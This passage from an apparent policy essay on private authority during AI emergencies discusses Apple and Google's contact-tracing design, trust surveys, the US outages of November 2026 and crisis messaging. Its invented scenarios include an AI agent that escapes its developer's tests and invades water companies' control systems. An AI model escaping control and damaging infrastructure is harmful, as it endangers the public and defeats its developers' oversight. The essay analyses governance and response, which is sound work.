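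In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf tied governments' democratic legitimacy to their capacity to solve problems. A state that has prepared nothing for an AI emergency therefore has a weaker claim to exclude people who have prepared. Keohane proposes lower standards where the state is weak. In comments printed with Keohane's lecture, Scharpf notes that this implies the standards must rise again as the capacity to govern grows. The same idea suits emergencies, where people can reasonably accept a private decision in the first hour that they should reject in the third week.

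A captured government poses a different problem. The ministers in RAND Europe's exercise had funded the developer of FlowGPT and knew only what it told them about the model. If they had signed an order that the developer had drafted, the decision would have been lawful but really the company's. The signature shouldn't be enough, even for strict democrats. Capture doesn't help the company's claim to authority either, because the company's influence corrupted the decision. The ministers need independent advice, from a public testing institute or another country's experts, for example.

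The government can also be the source of the danger. Suppose a president orders a developer to keep an escaped agent running because it is damaging a rival country's power grid, or to use the emergency to identify journalists' sources. A rule that only public bodies may decide would require the developer to comply, but Keohane's standards would not, because he holds that nobody should support institutions that persist in serious violations of human rights.

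A firm's right to refuse to take part in abuse doesn't give it a right to impose its own solution. Keohane thinks it worse to commit an injustice than to allow one, which helps to explain why refusing needs less justification than imposing. The developer could switch off the agent without gaining any say over the country's foreign policy. Refusal can still endanger people who rely on the service, as Starlink's coverage in Ukraine showed, and a company might describe any unwelcome regulation as tyranny. Companies should therefore reserve this kind of refusal for threats to the most basic rights, such as physical security and liberty, and argue about other policies in court or in public.

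### Apple, Google and the contact-tracing apps

In most of these examples the firm either gives an order or refuses one, but in 2020 Apple and Google constrained elected governments through the design of a product. Many governments wanted an app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Apple and Google make the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, so such an app could work well only if their software allowed it.

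The two companies announced a joint system on 10 April 2020 and released it on 20 May. It worked like this:

1. Each phone used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to broadcast a random code that changed every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Phones nearby stored the codes they received.
3. A person who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their own codes.
4. Other phones downloaded those keys and looked for matches. A phone that found a long enough contact at close range warned its owner.

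The matching took place on people's phones, so no central server recorded who had met whom. Apple and Google allowed only public health authorities to use the system, generally with one app per country, and barred those apps from collecting location data.

Britain and France wanted a centralised design, in which an infected person's phone would send the codes it had received to a public server. Officials could then have studied how the virus was spreading and adjusted the warnings. But Apple restricted Bluetooth for apps running in the background, and it refused France's request to lift the restriction for centralised apps. France's digital minister, Cédric O, publicly regretted the refusal.

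Britain tested its own app on the Isle of Wight in May. The app detected 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The Apple–Google system detected 99% of both, though it was worse at judging distance. On 18 June the government gave up its own design and switched to Apple and Google's.

France released its centralised app on 2 June. In the first three weeks, people downloaded it about 1.9 million times, and it warned 14 people. The app for England and Wales, which used the Apple–Google system, appeared in September. *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the app prevented about 284,000 infections by the end of 2020 by one method and 594,000 by another, with wide margins of error for both. The French and British results aren't directly comparable, because France launched when infections were low and England and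 Wales launched as they were rising. Nobody knows how well a centralised app would have worked if Apple had cooperated fully.

The firms' case begins with the risk that governments would misuse a record of everyone's contacts. In April 2020, hundreds of scientists warned that a centralised system could become a tool for surveillance. Singapore's government had assured people that data from its centralised app would be used only to trace contacts, but in January 2021 it told parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Apple and Google also sold phones in countries with much weaker courts than France's, and making an exception for France would have made it harder to refuse one elsewhere. People who feared surveillance might also not have installed a centralised app. And governments could decline to use the companies' system, as France did.

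The governments could reply that choosing between privacy and infection control was their job. They had data protection laws, regulators and courts to prevent abuse, and unlike Apple and Google, they had to answer to voters for the deaths. The companies' expertise in Bluetooth and encryption gave them no special insight into how much privacy a society should give up to save lives. Raz's second condition supports the governments here, because a society has good reason to answer this sort of question for itself.

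Britain's switch was not free consent either. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak country's membership of the WTO is hardly voluntary if staying out would be very costly. Britain had to accept the companies' terms or keep an app that failed to detect almost all iPhones. The companies gave no orders, but they set rules and rewarded apps that complied by giving them access to Bluetooth. That is enough to count as ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense.

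The original design still had a good claim to acceptance. The companies produced it quickly and published how it worked, and it protected basic rights in countries where the government might not have. Their claim was weaker a year later, in April 2021, when they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have let people who tested positive share a list of places where they had checked in. Sharing would have been voluntary, and by then the government had had a year to debate the matter in parliament.

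The companies could say that they were applying a rule they had announced at the start, and that an exception would have brought requests from less trustworthy governments. They could have addressed that risk by publishing conditions for exceptions, such as a specific law, an independent data protection regulator and a right for users to sue. France and Britain would have had a realistic chance of qualifying, but a government that ignored its own courts would not.

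### Conditions for acceptable private action

The theories support five similar conditions for private emergency decisions, though for different reasons and not with equal force.

| Condition | Why the theories support it | How far Apple and Google met it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mandate | It gives voters some say (Scharpf) and lets people know in advance whose instructions to follow (Raz) | They announced the system without a public mandate; health authorities then decided whether to use it |
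| Published reasons | Outsiders can check and challenge the decision (Buchanan and Keohane) | They published the technical design and their main rules |
| Time limits | Good results can make up for lost participation only during the emergency (Schmidt) | They promised to switch the system off region by region, but kept that decision for themselves |
| Outside review | Firms may be biased, and others can't check their expertise alone (Raz, Buchanan and Keohane) | Researchers could study the published design but had no general right to inspect the companies' software |
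| Remedy | People need a way to challenge the measures and repair the harm (Schmidt) | Governments could appeal only to the companies |

In this case, outside review revealed a privacy flaw that a company's own assurances would not have. In early 2021, researchers at the privacy firm AppCensus found that Google's version recorded sensitive data in a log that some preinstalled apps on Android phones could read. After journalists reported the flaw that April, Google said it was fixing it.

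A mandate need not cover every detail. A legislature could authorise cloud providers to impose the 72-hour suspensions described earlier, require them to tell a named agency at once, and give customers an appeal and compensation for mistakes. A provider could then act in the first hour without prior approval, and a public body would decide whether to extend the suspension.

The theories disagree most about a firm that gets excellent results without a mandate. Suppose a developer discovers at 3 am that a rival's model is about to damage hospital equipment. No official answers the phone, so the developer tells every hospital to disconnect the model. The developer is right, and has a long public record of being right. Under Raz's test, hospitals that know this record may have a duty to obey. Buchanan and Keohane would probably count the lack of a better alternative in the developer's favour,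 but still expect it to justify itself publicly afterwards. Scharpf holds that good results can't fully replace giving the governed a say. Schmidt holds that they can temporarily make up for the lack of a say, as long as the process isn't corrupt or biased.

The disagreement matters most if a hospital refuses to disconnect. Its managers might have a patient on the equipment whom they can't safely move. On Raz's theory, the developer may then have no authority over that hospital, because its managers know something decisive that the developer doesn't. A strict democrat would say that the developer never had authority over any hospital, and that those that disconnected were following good advice.

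## Public trust: when the able are not believed

People can die in an emergency if hospital managers don't believe an AI developer and ignore a warning they have good reason to follow, or if they obey a developer that doesn't deserve to be believed.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which a person or organisation has or lacks. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) she describes trustworthy people as honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. She doesn't think more trust is a sensible aim in itself, since the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. Trust should also be specific to the task. O'Neill has said she might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a water company could trust a developer to identify its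 own runaway agent without trusting the developer to say when the agent's successor is safe to run.

Misplaced distrust did great damage during the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. Vinck, Pham and colleagues (2019) surveyed 961 adults in two affected cities and found that a quarter did not believe the outbreak was real. People who distrusted the authorities were less willing to accept a vaccine. Residents had reason to distrust the government in general, because it had failed to stop years of violence, but the vaccine worked, and those who refused it were left exposed to the disease.

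At Grenfell Tower in London, residents died because they trusted advice that was wrong. When fire broke out in June 2017, the fire service told people to stay in their flats, which is normally safe in a building designed to contain a fire. The tower's flammable cladding let the fire spread up the outside, but the service did not withdraw the advice for almost two hours. Seventy-two people died, and the public inquiry concluded in 2019 that an earlier evacuation would probably have saved lives.

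### Trust and capacity in four combinations

Trust and capacity can come apart in an AI emergency too. The examples in the table extend the invented attack on the water companies.

| Trust | Capacity | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A popular security firm with a tool that removes the software | Nobody checks the tool or keeps an alternative, so one error reaches every customer |
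| High | Low | A respected community group without technical advice | People follow sincere but useless instructions, such as boiling water that contains a chemical |
| Low | High | The developer whose agent escaped | Water companies hesitate to use the one tool that works |
| Low | Low | A ministry with no technical staff and a history of false reassurance | People rely on rumours and buy up supplies |

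The developer's trustworthiness is the hardest to judge, because a company that has just lost control of an agent may be the best able to help and still have reasons to hide things. Water companies that hesitate to install its software are being prudent, and a quick independent test of it would help them more than a reassuring statement.

### What the surveys measure

Pollsters ask about trust in several ways. The public relations firm Edelman asks people in many countries how much they trust institutions "to do what is right", and counts the top four answers on a nine-point scale as trust. Independent Sector, an association of American non-profits, has used a similar question. The Pew Research Center and Gallup mostly poll Americans and use different questions. Gallup runs one of its surveys with Bentley University.

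| Pollster | When and whom | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Late 2024, about 33,000 people in 28 countries | Institutions doing what is right | Business 62%, non-governmental organisations 58%, government 52% |
| Edelman | Published March 2024, international average and US | AI companies doing what is right | 53% internationally, 35% in the US |
| Pew | August 2024, 5,410 US adults | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
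| Gallup and Bentley | May 2025, about 3,000 US adults | Businesses using AI responsibly | 31% trusted them "some" or "a lot" |
| Gallup | June 2025, about 1,400 US adults | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | Small business 70%, big business 15%, Congress 10% |
| Pew | September 2025, about 3,400 US adults | Government in Washington doing what is right | 17% trusted it always or most of the time |
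| Independent Sector | 2024, about 3,000 US adults | Non-profits doing what is right | 57% |

These figures concern trust in organisations, which is separate from trust in AI itself, since a person can find a chatbot useful and think its maker reckless. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

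The results aren't directly comparable. Edelman's survey found much more trust in business than Gallup's found in big business, but Edelman's respondents come from 28 countries and may be thinking of small local businesses. The surveys also predate the attacks and breaches of 2026, so trust in AI companies may have fallen since.

The more worrying result for an emergency in the United States is that the government lacks the public trust to make a developer more credible. In the Pew survey of August 2024, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the share who doubted the companies. When Gallup asked in spring 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts. None of these polls measured how people would respond to an actual warning, and someone who tells a pollster he distrusts the government may still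 evacuate when a firefighter tells him to.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, American companies and agencies had to explain a run of alarming failures to an already suspicious public while rushing to patch software. Mother Jones reports that so many flaws were discovered the previous month that security staff called it "Black October". Many websites were taken offline to fix one of these flaws, in the programming language PHP, according to the Cato Institute.

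Between 11 and 17 November, nine organisations confirmed outages. Four other reports, about Gmail and three banks, were based only on customers' complaints, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*. The table lists the failures that drew the most attention.

| Date | Organisation | Official explanation | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | A software bug, extra traffic and missing server capacity | Little, though the findings were preliminary and Microsoft's own |
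| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New routers flooded old equipment with data | Why the routers did so |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | What the bug was and what triggered it |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technology problem | Nearly everything |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, then the patching of a flaw in PHP | Whether AI had found that flaw |

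Microsoft gave the fullest account, which IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises. Its engineers had introduced the bug in July without noticing it. In November, a routine switch in the Teams service sent more traffic through the affected servers while about 14% of capacity was already out of action. If the load was spread evenly, each remaining server was carrying about 16% more than usual before the extra traffic arrived. Servers began to fail, their work moved to the others, and more failed. At the worst point, over 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

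The FAA's failure began at about 3.30 pm on a Friday and affected 17 of its 22 main control centres. Old equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8.15 pm. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The network stabilised once the contractor L3Harris blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas.

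Investigators know how the flood disrupted flights, but the companies disagree about who caused it, and each one's explanation points towards the other. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a change from copper wire to fibre. Juniper, which made the routers where the flood began, had said that its device worked as the installer had configured it. Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA's public account still described the root cause as under investigation.

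### How far AI was involved

People who blamed AI could have meant at least three different things: that AI agents or hackers using AI had attacked the systems, that code written by AI had broken them, or that AI had found so many flaws that staff broke things while fixing them.

Nobody has published evidence of an attack. The claim about AI-written code came partly from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Two days earlier, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop. The two men were talking about slightly different things, but a worried traveller had little way of knowing that.

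Hurried patching is a better explanation for some of the trouble. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, linked the NSA's outage to a PHP patch. AI's role in that outage is less certain than Mother Jones suggested. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), The Record reported that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. Unnamed sources also linked most of the other outages to rapid patching with AI, but that doesn't fit the detailed accounts from Microsoft and the FAA. The Cato Institute extends the explanation to the banks, but Chase didn't mention a patch in its statement.

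The timing is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seemed. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages weren't connected. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted only three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, fewer than the typical five. If major outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will contain three or more. This calculation ignores the size of the outages, though, and that week Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports, its highest weekly total in a year.

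### Bots, rumours and reasonable suspicion

The monitoring firm PeakMetrics studied social media posts about six of the outages and attributed about 30% of those promoting conspiracy theories to suspected bots (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*). The most popular theory was that the outages were connected. Someone also invented a statement in which the head of JPMorgan Chase blamed Russian and North Korean hackers.

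In the discussion of an outage at the payroll company Workday, bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the others, so they were only somewhat more active on the conspiratorial side. If PeakMetrics classified the accounts correctly, people wrote most of the conspiratorial posts. A count of posts also doesn't show how many readers believed them. The Cato Institute suggests that bots pushed the idea that AI was to blame, which is a stronger claim than the published figures support.

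Silence probably helped the rumours spread. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, after the outage had passed 12 hours, though the number of annoyed customers was presumably growing too. Chopra (2024) reported in *Conspiracy theories take off after global IT crash* that similar theories had spread after the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, so people can suspect a plot even when AI isn't involved.

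In 2026, however, people had some reason to suspect that AI was involved. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The FAA had begun using new AI tools only days before the ground stop, though their supplier, Air Space Intelligence, denied that they had caused it. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) reports that the FBI warned that month about ARTEX, a freely available tool that criminals were using to automate break-ins, some of which took less than three hours. Hackers had in fact attacked a service used by the websites of 178 organisations, according to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026).

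Other rumours had no basis. Posts warned of a national blackout in 15 days, which was actually the backup date for a test of the emergency alert system. One video falsely showed President Trump announcing the blackout, and some Costco shoppers bought emergency supplies. Trump's actual response when asked about the outages, "It's life", reassured few of his critics.

### Who asked for an independent inquiry

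The organisations that had failed were mostly investigating themselves. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the FAA was working with L3Harris, whose installation was one of the things under investigation.

The United States used to have a body for this purpose, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined serious cyber incidents and published its lessons. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and has not replaced them. The board's former chair, Robert Silvers, said in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) that it was "critical to examine serious cyber incidents independently". Silvers is obviously attached to his old board, but a report from it would have been harder to dismiss than Microsoft's own account.

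Members of Congress asked for different things. Representative Delia Ramirez wanted investigations and promised to lead one if she gained a leading role on the homeland security committee. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted briefings. Senator Chuck Schumer asked the president and Clayton to form a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view that these were ordinary failures, with a report due by 1 December. The team might catch an error, but it would answer to the officials whose view it was checking. A bipartisan bill would instead create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

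An inquiry must also be able to report that nothing sinister happened. If the board had existed and found a bad router, people who distrust both Washington and L3Harris would have had a third source to consult.

### Companies prepare for public anger

AI companies expect a much worse version of that November week, in which the public correctly blames AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

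The planning focused on educating members of Congress. The executives knew new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would seek afterwards. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi relied largely on unnamed insiders, and their forecast may be wrong. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel calling Dario Amodei's warning of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

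The reported plans concern what happens to the industry after the disaster. Planning for public anger is sensible, and legislators who understand AI would probably write better laws, but a household without water would care more about whether the same executives had agreed on who would warn the water company. Some may well have, since the report covers only part of their planning. If they haven't, and that becomes known after an attack, the public will be right to distrust them.

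### What research on crisis communication supports

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cause people to trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC's news website. When readers saw a range around a number, their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure might be higher or lower, reduced trust more. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment, not emergencies, so they can't show how frightened people would react. They suggest that officials will lose less trust if they state uncertainty precisely than if they state it vaguely.

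By this standard, some officials did better than others in November. Bri Frost of the cybersecurity firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that organisations nearly always deny a cyberattack at first, usually before they have finished investigating, and that this damages trust even when they turn out to be right. Thomas Holton, who studies cybercrime at Michigan State University, told Fox 2 Detroit (*Is it AI?*) that a bare denial leaves people asking why the failure happened and how long the repair will take. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, chose his words better when he told Congress that his teams had seen "no malicious activity as of today" (Fox 5 DC, *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*). Mullin did give a number, saying he was 98% confident that no adversary was responsible, but he didn't explain where it came from, so nobody could judge it.

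People also need to know what to do. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), Mileti and Sorensen reviewed decades of disaster research and concluded that a good warning names the danger, the place, the time, the action to take and the source. They also found that people tend to check a warning with others before acting, so repeated and consistent messages work better than a single one. Carter, Drury and colleagues (2014) put about a hundred volunteers through a mock decontamination, and those who heard why it was necessary and exactly what to do were less confused than those who received brief orders.

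The evidence for trusted messengers is good but comes mostly from health. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses asked Americans to stay at home for the 2020 holidays. People in areas shown more of the videos travelled slightly less before Thanksgiving, and infections there were later about 3.5% lower. The trial didn't compare doctors with other speakers, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from who was talking.

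Trust built locally may matter more, but it cannot be arranged on the night of an attack. In Sierra Leone, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021) studied clinics that had been part of a randomised trial before Ebola arrived in 2014. Some clinics had held meetings where staff and residents agreed on improvements, and others had given awards to good nurses. During the epidemic, the areas around these clinics reported 62% more cases than the comparison areas, apparently because more sick people came forward. Fewer patients died. Philadelphia's churches did something similar for COVID-19 testing.

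### Can a suspected firm speak for itself?

Suppose that at 2 am the developer finds the first sign that its agent is inside the water companies' systems. It could send them this notice:

> An AI agent from one of our tests may be in your control systems. We have confirmed it at one company and are checking 40 more. Disconnect remote access now and run your pumps by hand. We don't know whether the water is safe. Your health department will tell you. We will write again at 4 am.

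A suspicious manager can act on most of this without trusting the developer. Disconnecting remote access for a night does little harm if the warning is false, and a call to a known number can confirm that the warning isn't an attacker's trick. People also have reason to believe the developer because its admission harms it. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), students rated an organisation as more credible if it disclosed its own crisis before others did. But a fictional company's crisis is a mild test, and the advantage would presumably disappear if the company were caught hiding part of the crisis.

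By 4 am the developer wants the companies to install its removal tool. Installing it requires much more trust, because a faulty or dishonest tool could make matters worse. At noon the developer wants to announce that the agent is gone, but nobody outside the firm can confirm that from a press release. The greater the harm if a firm is wrong or lying, the less it should rely on its own word. The developer can give the first warning itself, but a public testing institute or a rival security firm should examine the tool, and the health department should test the water and announce the result.

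The November cases fit this rule fairly well. Microsoft could explain its own bug because its account included figures and a timeline that other engineers could check for gaps. Air Space Intelligence was in a weaker position. It was probably telling the truth when it said its AI had not grounded the flights, but it would have had the same reason to say so if the AI had grounded them. Bedford's denial the next day helped only a little, because his agency had chosen the AI tools. Similarly, a statement distinguishing the two AI discoveries announced in the encryption warnings would have been more convincing from independent cryptographers on the first day than from the companies on the sixth.

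A developer may be tempted to give a reassuring script to whoever people trust most, such as a local doctor. She knows her patients but can't examine an AI agent. If the script is wrong, her patients may doubt her the next time she recommends a vaccine. She should repeat only what somebody competent has checked, say who checked it, and disclose any payment from the developer. She must also be free to correct the message publicly without asking the developer first.
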